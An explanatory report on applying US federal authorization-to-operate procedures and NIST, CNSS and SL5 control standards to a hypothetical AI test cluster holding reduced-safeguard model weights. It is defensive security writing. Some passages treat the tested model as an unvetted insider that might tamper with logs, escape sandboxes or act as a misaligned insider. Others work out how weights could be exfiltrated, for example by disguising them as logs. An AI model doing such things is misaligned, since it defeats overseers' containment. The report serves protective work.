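# Authorization to Operate for Secure AI Test Clusters: Lessons from Classified Systems

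## What authorization to operate means, and how it applies to an AI test cluster

An authorization to operate (ATO) is a written decision by a named official that a computer system may run because its remaining risk is acceptable. US federal agencies must have one for the systems they operate, from a benefits database to a classified battlefield network. The person who signs it, the authorizing official, is accountable for the risk. Agencies reach the decision by following the Risk Management Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the federal government.

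This procedure is a fairly good fit for companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time). Before releasing a model, a lab wants to know the worst it can do, such as writing working malware or guiding a novice toward a pathogen. Testers learn little from a model that refuses to try, so they run a version with reduced safeguards. The cluster of linked servers that runs this version then holds something worth stealing. The model may also act in unplanned ways, because testers often give it tools and let it write and run code.

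Anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, has the model without paying to train it. The research organization RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model, once somebody has the weights, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). These prices are from 2024, but the gap between training and running costs matters more than the exact figures. A thief also escapes the monitoring that a lab applies to its paying customers, and if the copy's safeguards have already been reduced, the thief is spared the work of removing them.

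### The seven steps

The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), a binding instruction, gives the most specific account of who does what. It splits the framework's seven steps into 47 tasks and assigns a responsible role to each. Eighteen tasks belong to the first step, *prepare*, and come before anyone chooses controls, which are individual security requirements such as two-person approval for copying model weights. The head of the organization states how much risk it will tolerate. The system owner, who is responsible for the system day to day, lists what needs protecting and makes a first risk assessment. The authorizing official draws the authorization boundary, the line around the hardware, software, people and data that the authorization will cover. The step produces a written risk strategy, the risk assessment and an entry in the organization's register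 of systems.

To *categorize* the system, its owner rates how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The authorizing official approves the rating, which goes into the security plan and shapes every later step. The rating leaves more room for judgment than is ideal. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study of the military approval process, describes guidance that lets commanders designate their own systems as national security systems. That label brings costlier requirements, and commanders tend to think their systems are critical. In a lab, the research lead who rates the cluster would probably lean toward a low rating, since a high one would mean losing time.

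The owner then *selects* controls, starting from a control baseline (the standard set for a system of that sensitivity) and tailoring it to the system. The security plan records each control, how the system will meet it, and how the owner will keep checking it. The authorizing official approves the plan at this stage, long before the final decision, so that disagreements over what the system needs can come up while they are still easy to resolve.

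The *Implement* step involves the least paperwork. The owner's engineers put the controls in place and correct the plan wherever it differs from the system they built.

Next, someone other than the builders must *assess* the result. The authorizing official chooses the assessor and decides how independent they must be. In the military, the assessor is the chief information security officer of the service or agency, who may formally delegate the job. The assessor checks whether each control is in place, works as intended and has the effect described in the plan, then records the findings in an assessment report. The owner fixes the urgent weaknesses right away. The rest go into the remediation plan, a dated list of known weaknesses and promised fixes that US officials call a plan of action and milestones.

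The owner now sends the authorizing official a package containing the security plan, assessment report and remediation plan. To *authorize* is to read the package, judge the remaining risk and sign a decision letter, which becomes the fourth document. The letter gives the verdict, the terms and conditions, and either an expiry date or a schedule of reviews. Under NIST (2021), the system owner cannot also be the authorizing official, because of the conflict of interest. A deputy may do all of the official's work except approve the package and accept the risk. Nobody may run the system while the decision is pending.

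The Department of Defense also requires authorizing officials to be government staff who know the technology, and their annual performance reviews cover how they handle the risk. They should come from the senior leadership of the part of the organization that needs the system, not only from the information technology office, so that the person weighing the risk also has a stake in getting the system. For a system whose risk is "high" or "very high", the chief information officer of the service or agency must also record agreement or disagreement before the official signs. The process seems to work less well in practice than intended. In Carroll's account, authorizing officials aren't held accountable for speed and have no budget for the controls they demand, which makes them more likely to refuse authorization and to favor technology they already know.

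*Monitor* lasts for the rest of the system's life. The owner tracks changes and updates the package, the assessor retests controls, and the authorizing official repeatedly decides whether the risk is still acceptable. The official may downgrade or revoke the authorization at any time. If the ongoing evidence is good enough, the official can drop the expiry date and let the authorization continue on that evidence. This is called continuous authorization. The step also covers disposal, which matters for any drive that has held model weights.

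### What the official can decide

The Department of Defense lists four outcomes, including a full ATO, an ATO with conditions, and a denial. A full ATO lets the system run for its intended purpose. An ATO with conditions lets it run within stated limits, such as fewer users, heavier logging, or some functions switched off, or while the owner repairs stated weaknesses. A denial keeps a new system off and stops all activity on one that is already running.

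The fourth outcome, an interim authorization to test, is mostly unsuitable for an AI test cluster, despite its name. The U.S. Army's *Amplifying Guidance for an Interim Authorization to Test* (2024) limits it to tests that need live data or a real operating environment. Nobody may use the system for its real work in the meantime, and the authorization ends when the test does, after 18 months at most. The Army's testers examine the system itself. An AI test cluster is used to examine models, which is its ordinary work and continues for years, so it needs a full authorization, with conditions if necessary. The interim kind suits the weeks in which engineers test the cluster itself before research begins. Following the Army's limit on live data, they should use dummy weights of the right size until a test requires the real ones.

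Older texts describe the same process in terms that match the current ones almost one for one. Agencies used to call it "certification and accreditation". Certification was the technical check of the controls, and accreditation was the manager's decision to accept what the check had found. Howard's *Glossary* uses the older vocabulary, with an accreditation boundary, an accreditation package for the "designated approving authority", and an accreditation letter that gives the decision and its rationale.

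The changeover took most of a decade. NIST's *Guide for Applying the Risk Management Framework to Federal Information Systems* (2010), written jointly with the defense and intelligence communities, laid out six steps and emphasized ongoing authorization in place of an occasional certificate. The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework (RMF) for DoD Information Technology (IT)* (2014) replaced the military's own certification and accreditation process. In a companion instruction, the Department of Defense (2014) gave accrediting authorities their present title of authorizing officials. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) added a seventh step, prepare.

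### Whose rules apply, and to what

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) makes the head and the chief information officer of each federal civilian agency responsible for protecting the agency's systems. These agencies follow NIST's standards. At CMS, which runs Medicare and Medicaid, the chief information officer is the authorizing official.

NIST's standards do not automatically apply to national security systems, broadly those that handle classified information or directly serve military and intelligence missions. The Committee on National Security Systems, a separate interagency body, sets the rules for categorizing these systems and choosing their controls. The military's instruction combines the committee's rules with NIST's seven steps. Special access programs, which restrict information more tightly than its classification level alone would, have an additional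 implementation guide. The Department of Defense's *DoD Special Access Program (SAP) Program Manager's (PM) Handbook* (2015) explains that guide to managers.

In the intelligence agencies, the power to authorize systems comes from the chief information officer of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A military system that takes in sensitive compartmented information (intelligence under extra restrictions that protect sources and methods) needs an authorization from the intelligence side as well as a military one. Carroll notes that a few officials can grant both, but in most cases the program manager must satisfy two officials. Companies that hold classified data under contract follow the rules of the National Industrial Security Program. For military contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency grants the authorization.

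The older term "accreditation" is still used for rooms. Intelligence agencies accredit a sensitive compartmented information facility after they inspect its walls, doors, locks, alarms and soundproofing, and people may then discuss and store the restricted material inside. Running a computer there requires a separate system authorization, which also covers accounts, software, network links and procedures. AI labs should distinguish between the two when they look for space. A data hall built to the standard of an intelligence facility may stop a burglar, but that standard has no bearing on whether a remote employee can copy the weights over the network.

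A system's security plan can cite the building's guards and locks as controls that somebody has already assessed, so the system's owner doesn't have to prove them again. This is called inheritance. It also works for shared digital services, such as a common login system or a central log store. Carroll reports that when an application is designed to run on one of the government's pre-approved software platforms, the platform can satisfy more than 80 percent of the required controls.

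Reciprocity is the wider idea that one authority accepts another's security assessment instead of repeating it. In the Department of Defense, once the central risk committee accepts a system's risk on behalf of the whole enterprise, a receiving organization may not refuse to deploy the system. Reciprocity is weaker elsewhere. Carroll explains that an existing ATO does not transfer with the software, although program managers and vendors often believe it does. The official approved a combination of people, procedures and technology for a particular mission, so another organization using the same software needs a new decision. The second official may still use the first one's package as evidence and accept the risk for a different organization's data without ordering a new assessment.

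The distinction matters in practice for AI. Suppose a lab approves its cluster for a trained team of ten to test models' hacking ability. If another team wants to test biological knowledge on the same machines, with different data and less experienced staff, it can reuse nearly all the evidence, but someone still has to accept the new risk.

### The example cluster

The framework lets each organization decide how strong its protection must be, based on its tolerance for risk. For model weights, RAND defined five security levels after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs. SL2 stops most opportunistic professional attackers who put in moderate effort. SL3 stops most criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 stops most routine operations by the leading state hacking organizations, and SL5 stops most top-priority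 operations by the most capable of those organizations. The scale covers only theft of the weights. RAND deliberately excluded the integrity and availability of the model and the misuse of legitimate access to it. A cluster could therefore reach SL4 and still let a model under test tamper with its own logs.

The example used from here on is a hypothetical cluster of 512 accelerators, the specialized chips that run large models, in 64 servers of eight. Sixty researchers use it and six administrators maintain it. It stores one frontier model in a version with reduced safeguards, whose weights take up about two terabytes. It also stores the test questions, some of which touch on weapons, and transcripts of the model's answers. The transcripts deserve more care than they usually get, because someone could misuse a good answer to a dangerous question even without access to the model.

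Four network links connect the cluster to the rest of the lab. The first brings in weights from the network where the lab trains its models. Researchers log in over the second, through a gateway that sends only a picture of the screen to their laptops. The third brings in software from an internal library of vetted packages. The fourth carries out logs and reviewed results. There is no route to the public internet.

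The authorization boundary includes the 64 servers, their storage and internal network, the job-scheduling software, the login gateway, and the 66 people and their procedures. A smaller area inside the boundary, the weight enclave, isolates the systems that have direct access to the weights. The gateway is outside the enclave. The laptops, the training network, the building and the lab's company-wide login service are outside the boundary, though the cluster inherits controls from the building and the login service.

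Each of those choices is debatable. Including the training network in the boundary would make the assessment enormous. Limiting the boundary to the enclave would leave the gateway to another authorization, or to none. Leaving the login service outside the boundary is the choice most likely to cause problems, because anyone who administers that service can create a cluster user. The six administrators inside the boundary therefore have to trust people outside it. The authorization package should state this dependence explicitly, and the authorizing official should either accept it or require a separate login system.

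An AI test cluster is fairly easy to categorize. Loss of confidentiality would be grave and probably irreversible. Integrity matters almost as much, since a lab may use the test results to decide whether to release a model. Availability matters least, because an outage delays research and harms no one outside the lab.

The model is harder to fit into the paperwork because it is both an asset to protect and something that issues commands on the cluster, as a user does. The security plan should list it as both and treat it as an unvetted user. Federal practice reopens an authorization after a significant change, meaning one likely to substantively affect the system's security, and installing a new application can count. A lab may load a new version of the model every week. Reopening the decision for every version would stop research, but never reopening it would let the risk grow without the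 official's knowledge. The decision letter has to set the threshold in advance, for instance by allowing further versions of an already tested model and requiring a new review of anything markedly more capable.

A private lab that runs such a cluster for its own research normally needs no government authorization unless it takes on classified work or operates the cluster on an agency's behalf. Otherwise, the lab can choose whether to use the framework. NIST offered its 2010 guide to nongovernmental organizations on a voluntary basis, and NIST (2024) describes the framework as suitable for organizations of any type, size or sector.

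A lab can easily copy the boundary, the four documents, and the rule that the person who runs the system may not be the one who accepts its risk. Copying the whole federal process is harder to defend. Critics call it slow and duplicative, and Carroll looked for baseline figures on how long approvals take but found none, so a lab that copied everything could not estimate the delay. The official's independence is the hardest part to reproduce. A federal authorizing official has the backing of a statute and a chain of delegated authority, whereas a private company's chief executive can overrule the official unless the board has prevented it.

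## Federal control baselines for classified systems and supercomputers

The owner of a federal system starts with security requirements from NIST's catalog of controls, Special Publication (SP) 800-53. NIST has sorted part of the catalog into three baselines called low, moderate and high. An AI lab can start from these too, because any organization, including a private company, can use NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*. But the baselines are a rather poor match for a cluster of accelerators that holds model weights that could be stolen, so a lab should expect to tailor them heavily.

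### From a rating to a list of controls

The catalog has 20 families of controls, such as access control, media protection and incident response. Each control has a code. AC-2 covers the management of user accounts, and AC-2(5), an optional addition to it, covers logging out inactive users. Including such additions, the low baseline has 149 controls and the high baseline 370, according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, a searchable copy of the catalog. The moderate baseline has 287. A large part of the catalog belongs to no baseline. Access control, for example, has 147 entries (counting withdrawn ones), of which 11 are in the low baseline, 39 in the moderate and 46 in the high. Owners can add controls from the rest of the catalog if they need them.

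The baseline depends on how the system's owner rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. A low rating means limited harm, moderate means serious harm, and high means severe or catastrophic harm. Civilian agencies use the highest of the three ratings to set the baseline for the whole system, a rule called the "high water mark". A public flood-warning service holds no secrets, but people may die if it goes down, so it gets the full high baseline, including strict confidentiality controls. NIST's reason for the rule is that the three objectives depend on one another, so a failure in one usually affects the others. For instance, an intruder who reads an administrator's password can use it to change records or shut the system down.

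The rule can be wasteful when only one rating is high, and NIST lists 56 controls, each supporting a single objective, that owners may lower or remove. They may do so if the original rating for that objective was lower, a risk assessment supports the change, and the change does not weaken protection of the information that security depends on. Of the 56, 39 serve only availability (backup sites, spare telecommunications lines, emergency power), 10 only confidentiality and 7 only integrity. The exception therefore mostly helps systems that can tolerate downtime, such as an AI test cluster.

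Owners can also swap in a compensating control that gives comparable protection by other means. NIST's example is a small organization that can't divide sensitive duties among several people, so it audits more often instead. Cost is an acceptable reason for a swap, but NIST requires owners to account for every control in the baseline and to record a risk-based reason for removing any of them.

For a lab, the gaps in the baselines matter more than the surplus controls. NIST designed the baselines for general-purpose networked systems with many users. It lists several conditions that even the high baseline doesn't address, including malicious insiders and advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and usually state-backed attackers who stay hidden in a network for long periods. The baselines get stricter as the potential harm from a breach grows, whereas RAND's security levels rise with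 the strength of the attacker, so a lab could put all 370 controls in the high baseline in place and still not know which RAND level it had reached.

### Three ratings instead of one

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) starts from NIST's baselines but rejects the high water mark. Under CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), a system keeps its three ratings, written as, for example, M-M-H for moderate confidentiality, moderate integrity and high availability. CNSS's tables show which objectives each control supports, and the system owner selects the controls that match each rating. The flood-warning service would get strong availability controls without strict confidentiality controls.

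The system owner begins by listing every type of information on the system. Each type is rated by its information owner, even if that person works in another organization. The system's ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability are each the highest that any type received. In a lab, the team that trained the model would rate its weights, and the team that wants to use the cluster couldn't get the rating lowered. Managers also may not change a rating because they want fewer controls. They must instead justify removing each control during tailoring. This seems a good defense against a research lead who leans toward a low rating to save time.

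CNSS is also stricter about the reasons for tailoring out a control. An owner may not do so for lack of money or staff, and must record the shortfall where the authorizing official will see it.

Unlike NIST, the committee assumes that insider threats exist and that advanced persistent threats are targeting the system and may already be inside it. It adds controls to address these threats, but describes the resulting baselines as minimal protection. The baselines don't cover classified data, which needs an overlay. An overlay is a published set of adjustments that experts have agreed on for a class of systems. NRC's *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents*, a reading list from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists the classified systems overlay as an attachment to the committee's instruction. Other overlays cover spacecraft, intelligence data, and equipment that passes information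 between networks of different classification. If two overlays conflict, the authorizing official helps decide which one takes precedence.

CNSS is right that separate ratings put controls where the system needs them and reduce tailoring later. But NIST, which uses the high water mark, is right to worry that the security objectives depend on one another. Although an AI test cluster doesn't need a second site, somebody could steal the weights undetected if its logging goes offline while jobs keep running. A lab is probably better off with separate ratings, provided somebody checks for such dependencies.

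### How Impact Level 6 is built up

The Department of Defense stacks these layers when it vets commercial clouds. Its *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a security requirements guide, sorts data into impact levels. Level 2 is for unclassified information that needs no special control, and level 4 is for controlled unclassified information. Level 5 adds unclassified national security systems, and level 6 is for classified information up to Secret. Missions above Secret follow other policies, according to the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025), the Defense Information Systems Agency's companion guide for the department's own cloud users.

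Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, which follows an earlier edition of the guide, describes how a provider reaches level 6. The provider starts with an authorization at the High level of FedRAMP, the program that vets cloud services for civilian agencies against NIST's controls. It then adds the department's extra controls, known as FedRAMP+, most of which level 5 also requires. It also applies a classified overlay. The department may still ask for more before it grants a provisional authorization.

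The provider must also keep level 6 data on dedicated infrastructure, in a facility approved for the data's classification or higher. Reviewers check that DISA's catalog lists the cloud service at level 6, following a checklist reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2024).

The dedicated hardware is the part most worth copying for an AI lab, because it removes attacks in which one customer of a shared cloud spies on another. Copying the whole level makes less sense. The level is a label for handling government secrets, and a lab can't award it to itself. Its controls also come from baselines for general-purpose systems, and some of them work badly on a supercomputer.

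### Controls that fit supercomputers badly

The supercomputer is the closest thing most agencies have to an AI test cluster, since it is also a large set of linked servers that many researchers share. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides such machines into four zones. Users log in through the access zone. The computing zone runs their jobs, on anything from a few servers to tens of thousands. The data storage zone holds very large files and lets many servers read them at once. Administrators control the machine from the management zone, where the job scheduler also runs. The example cluster has much the same layout, with its login gateway in the access zone, its 64 servers forming the computing zone, and its weight enclave covering both computing and storage.

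Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues wrote a conceptual guide, not a checklist, but it includes a practical warning. On most supercomputers, the servers that connect to the shared storage also enforce its file permissions, so a rogue machine that connects can read everything. In an AI lab that would include the model weights, so the list of machines that may connect to the weight storage deserves as much care as the list of people with accounts.

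Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) then adapted NIST's controls to these machines. Their overlay, SP 800-234, which NIST released in final form in May 2026, starts from the moderate baseline and tailors 60 controls. The draft from a year earlier, NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), also tailored 60 and shows how light the tailoring is. It added a limit on simultaneous sessions to the 287 moderate controls, and left 228 of the resulting 288 unchanged. For more than half of the 60 it tailored, NIST only added a discussion of how the control works on a supercomputer, without formal guidance on changing it.

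Malware scanning is a poor fit for supercomputers. An office computer can scan its whole disk overnight, but a supercomputer's shared storage is often too large for that, and having every server scan the same files slows the storage down for everyone. In the draft, NIST let operators adjust scanning for each zone. It preferred that they monitor programs as they run and that users' own computers scan files before sending them. Researchers' laptops in the example cluster only receive a picture of the screen, so the lab would scan files at the two places they enter, the software library and the link from the training network.

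Encrypting traffic between servers is also difficult. NIST thought it might not yet be practical inside a supercomputer, where servers exchange large amounts of data at high speed. It kept encryption for outside connections and suggested using a private network, unreachable from outside, in place of encryption for internal ones. This protects fairly well against outsiders but does little against a dishonest administrator or a tampered network switch, either of which might read the weights as they pass between servers.

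Office systems periodically require users to log in again. On a supercomputer, a forced login can interrupt a long job, so operators often set the interval to infinity. The draft accepted this for ordinary users and suggested a screen lock to compensate, but still required administrators to log in again. A screen lock stops someone who sits down at an empty desk, but malicious software already on the laptop can still use the open session.

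A list of approved software is supposed to block any program that nobody has vetted, but researchers write new programs all the time, so the list would never be up to date. NIST let them run their own code without special privileges and told operators to keep it out of the management and storage zones. This compromise depends on the researchers being reasonably trustworthy, but in an AI test cluster an unvetted model also writes code.

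NIST's draft advice on logging sets the wrong priorities for AI testing. Because a large machine can produce far more log data than anyone can store, the draft ranks the machine's zones by how detailed their logs should be, with management first, access second, and storage and computing last. This ranking makes sense if the main danger is an intruder or a rogue administrator, but a model under test runs its commands in the computing zone, where a lab following the draft would keep its least detailed logs. The lab should log those commands in full and save space elsewhere, for example by removing the duplicate entries that parallel jobs create.

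The draft was stricter than usual in one respect that suits AI labs, recommending that operators clear each accelerator's memory before the next user gets it. NIST gave no figures for how much these controls would slow a machine down, so a lab can't tell from the overlay whether a particular compromise was necessary.

### From supercomputers to AI data centers

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares supercomputers with the data centers that train and run AI models. NIST published it as a draft, SP 800-239, in July 2026, after the White House's AI Action Plan called for standards for high-security AI data centers. The agency took comments until September 25 and does not appear to have published a later version by early December.

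The same four zones apply to AI data centers, but the machines inside them differ. These data centers pack accelerators more densely, use more kinds of them, and calculate with less precise numbers to save time, memory and power. Operators increasingly run jobs in containers, isolated environments that share the server's operating system. The access zone changes most, with a gateway that receives requests for the model, passes them to the right servers, and can filter both prompts and answers. The management zone has more to monitor because a prompt can be an attack.

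Many of the threats that Guo and Tomlinson list concern services open to the public. Customers might copy a model by training another one on its answers, or overload it with costly requests. A closed cluster with 60 known users has less of this to fear, although a document that testers feed to the model can still contain hostile instructions. Other threats apply in full:

- Malicious code can arrive with an ordinary software package, as it did in December 2022 with PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library.
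- Each server has a small management processor that works independently of the operating system. An attacker who takes it over can change how the server starts up and get underneath the usual security controls.
- A program may break out of its container and reach the server underneath, or read what the previous user left in an accelerator's memory.
- An insider can misuse legitimate access, and Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders too, because they act autonomously.

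The point about agents supports treating the model as an unvetted user. NIST wrote its baselines in 2020, before labs had agents that could do much with an account, so a lab will have to apply controls meant for people and see where they fail.

The remedies in the draft are broad, and none comes with control codes or settings, so a lab would have to work those out itself. Guo and Tomlinson advise operators to log every query and response, and to require a person's approval for critical actions such as putting a model into production. High-security sites can also limit how fast data enters and leaves. Each server should start from a tamper-resistant chip that checks the server's software before it runs. They also recommend confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates data while it is in use, even from the data center's operators. For a test cluster, this is probably their most valuable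 suggestion, since it protects against a dishonest administrator and a private network doesn't.

Guo and Tomlinson's advice also conflicts somewhat with the supercomputer overlay, which came out less than three months earlier and also has Guo as first author. The overlay's draft lets a user who has passed a strong identity check at the entrance move between servers without repeating it. Guo and Tomlinson recommend zero trust, which means checking every user, device and program continuously. They expect better security hardware to reconcile this with high performance, but don't estimate how much the checks would slow the system. A lab could compromise by checking every request that reaches the weight storage or the management systems, while letting servers that run the same job communicate freely.

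The draft covers only the computing environment. NIST has left the building, power and cooling, supply chain management and staff to a related project. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centers still lack established standards. For now, labs that want specific controls have to look at newer proposals such as the SL5 standard. The draft could still become binding on some labs. Lawyers at Wiley Rein note in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that it is voluntary for private companies but that earlier NIST publications have become requirements in federal contracts.

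### Rating and tailoring the example cluster

The example cluster can borrow from all of these documents. Following the committee's method, the lab first rates each type of information.

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | High | High | Low |
| Test questions | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Transcripts of answers | High | High | Low |
| Test results | Moderate | High | Low |
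| Logs | Moderate | High | Low |

The highest rating in each column gives H-H-L. The low availability rating for logs is the hardest to defend. It is justified only if the scheduler halts all jobs whenever logging fails, so that an outage delays research but can't hide a theft.

Under the civilian rule, H-H-L makes this a high system, and the lab starts from the 370 controls of the high baseline. The supercomputer overlay is too weak to start from, because it rests on the moderate baseline, but its advice is still useful for the controls that appear in both. The lab can next go through NIST's 39 availability-only controls and remove most of the ones that the baseline includes. It also has to add protection against the insiders and state-backed attackers that NIST left out. Four of its decisions might look like this in the security plan:

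| Decision | Control | Recorded reason | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Dual authorization, AC-3(2): two people must approve any copying of the weights | The baseline doesn't address insiders, and any one of six administrators could otherwise copy the weights alone | Two people may collude |
| Add | Prevention of exfiltration, SC-7(10): no more than 10 gigabytes a day may leave the cluster | The weights take up two terabytes, so stealing them over the network would take months | A thief may use another route, such as a stolen drive |
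| Drop | Alternate processing site, CP-7 | Availability is low, and an outage harms no one outside the lab | A fire could stop research for months |
| Replace | List of approved software, CM-7(5): model-written code runs in disposable sandboxes instead | The model writes new programs constantly, so no list could keep up | Code may escape from a sandbox |

If outgoing data is limited to 10 gigabytes a day, stealing two terabytes of weights would take 200 days. A thief who first halved their size by converting them to a less precise format would need 100 days, which still gives the lab time to notice. But the same link carries the cluster's logs. If those came to 100 gigabytes a day, the limit would have to rise with them, and someone who disguised the weights as logs could get the full set out in 20 days. The lab should measure its normal traffic before setting the limit, and summarize the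 logs inside the cluster if they are large.

The low availability rating is a better justification for dropping the second site than cost, because it doesn't depend on the lab's budget. Another 512 accelerators would be very expensive, but the committee's rules don't allow the lab to remove a control for lack of money.

Replacing the software list is the riskiest of the four decisions. The overlay was written with researchers' code in mind, for which running without privileges may be enough. Code from a model with reduced safeguards needs a stronger barrier. It should run in a sandbox with no network connection and no route to the weight storage, and the lab should delete the sandbox after each test. Guo and Tomlinson warn about programs that break out of containers, so the authorizing official should ask for the results of escape attempts before approving the replacement.

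### What agreement among experts is worth

These documents rest entirely on expert judgment. The final supercomputer overlay has 17 authors, from NIST, NASA, the Department of Defense, several national laboratories, two universities and a state supercomputer center. NIST also puts changes to its baselines through public review. When so many people who run such systems agree on a list, a lab that works through it is unlikely to miss a whole subject, such as the disposal of old drives or the accounts of departing staff. The list may be slanted, though, because people who run supercomputers want them to be fast, and none of the 17 gave an AI company as their affiliation.

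Their agreement is much weaker evidence that the controls stop attacks. NIST and CNSS explain why they chose each baseline's contents, but they don't compare how often attackers break into systems with the high baseline and the moderate one. The closest they come is a column in the CNSS tables that marks controls related to MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of techniques real attackers have used. A check mark there means experts see a connection between the control and known techniques, but it doesn't show how often the control works.

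The coverage also may not extend to AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* surveys widely used standards, including SP 800-53, to find where their assumptions about architecture and visibility don't hold in AI data centers. Assessors may miss such a gap because they check a system against its own security plan. If the plan omitted the sandbox, the example cluster could pass on all 370 controls and still let the model's code reach the weights.

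## Control standards written for AI labs and AI testing

NIST's baselines don't specify most of the AI-specific controls a lab needs, and since 2025 several groups have tried to fill the gap. The most detailed attempt is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that aims to make labs able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Few labs could adopt the whole draft, but its central idea, a small isolated zone for model weights inside a larger research network, suits a test cluster well. The draft is weakest on containing the model under test, a subject the Australian government addressed in November 2026.

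### The SL5 draft and its attacker

Thiergart, Tzfati and four colleagues released version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026, drawing on input from about 100 engineers and specialists at frontier labs, government and data center companies. They thank OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, among others, but note that this doesn't imply endorsement.

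The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a web edition dated June 4, is still version 0.1 and contains 43 controls in 10 families. According to MATS, a research training program, the group has since moved on to building mock SL5 data centers with frontier labs.

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts whose knowledge is years ahead of anything public. The attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, using infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The typical defender is a lab close to automating its own AI research. Such a lab's models may be worth more for speeding up its internal research than for the revenue they bring in from customers, which makes it easier to justify cutting them off from the outside world. Isolating a test cluster is even easier to justify, since nobody outside the lab needs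 to use it.

Unlike RAND's scale, the draft covers more than theft of the weights. It also protects research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, the data models take in (which an attacker could poison) and the answers they give (which an attacker could use to train a copy). The draft counts misaligned models, meaning ones that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, as a type of insider threat. But version 0.1 has no measures specific to them, on the grounds that defenses against states overlap with those a lab would need against misaligned models.

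The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, partly because many high-security organizations already use that catalog and partly because an overlay shows only what is new. Each entry reproduces NIST's text, adds guidance and sometimes fills in a blank that NIST leaves to the organization. For example, NIST's control on entry vestibules leaves the locations blank, and the Task Force specifies every entrance and exit of the secure area.

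The overlay deliberately covers only what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. Later versions will build on Impact Level 6, the military's level for classified cloud data. The current version has no controls from the catalog's families for audit logs, incident response, or assessment and authorization, so a lab that put only its 43 controls in place would have a shielded building but no general plan for logging or for responding to a break-in. Ten of the 43 mostly refer the reader to NIST's guide on supply chain security.

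### A network inside a network

The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. It can cover several sites, including a city office, if encrypted links join them. Traffic on each link passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic.

This network contains the weight enclaves, which run everything that needs direct access to the most sensitive weights, including training, fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model), inference (running the model to get answers) and research on the model's internal computations. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Less dangerous models and all other work run in the wider network.

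Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. Weights are usually far larger than anything researchers need to take out, so a low enough limit makes theft impractical even if nobody notices the attempt. The draft gives no figure for the limit and leaves it as an open question. At the example cluster's limit of 10 gigabytes a day, stealing the weights would take 200 days, which isn't long for an attacker who can spend years. Stretching that to five years would mean lowering the limit to about 1.1 gigabytes a day. At roughly four bytes per token, that still allows about 275 million tokens of text a day, or more than four million for each of the 60 researchers, so people who only read the model's answers would hardly notice the limit.

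Researchers who study the model's internals would certainly use up the day's data allowance. Suppose the model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token. A full record would take two megabytes per token and use up the allowance after 550 tokens, or about a page of text. The researchers would have to run their analysis inside the enclave and send out only the results. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth this way, and also by removing the model's hidden reasoning from its answers. Removing the reasoning is a poor choice for a test cluster, because testers often need it to tell whether a model failed a task or chose not to do it. The lab should at least keep a full copy of the reasoning in the enclave.

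The limit also does not protect small secrets. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a conference talk, that an idea that gives a lab its lead can be a couple of lines of code. A transcript that explains how to make a weapon is just as easy to smuggle out. The lab has to rely on monitoring and on the honesty of its staff to protect these secrets.

The strictest rule is that no code may run in an enclave until someone has tested and cryptographically signed it, so that the machine can check that it is running exactly the approved version. Interactive coding is banned there, so researchers can't type a line, look at the result and try another, which is how a lot of exploratory research is done.

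The rules are looser in the wider network, where researchers can run code that hasn't been through full human review. Models can write experiments and run them in confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges. Software outside those machines should still come from an approved list, although labs may weigh security against speed.

To follow this plan, the example cluster would have to split its 64 servers, with those that run the model inside the enclave and the sandboxes for model-written code outside it. The model would send commands to the sandboxes as text and get the output back, which takes little bandwidth. The cluster would also have to remove the link that brings in weights from the training network, because both ends hold weights and enclaves may not connect directly. Staff would instead carry each new version over on an encrypted drive, which would be inconvenient but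 workable even with a new version every week.

This may be a serious obstacle for training. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several encryption devices in series. If no one can, large transfers between enclaves will still have to be carried on drives, which could rule out training one model at several sites. They speculate about training in which sites exchange updates by courier once a day, and they ask for better ideas. A test cluster in one building mostly avoids the problem.

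### Rooms, staff, chips and data

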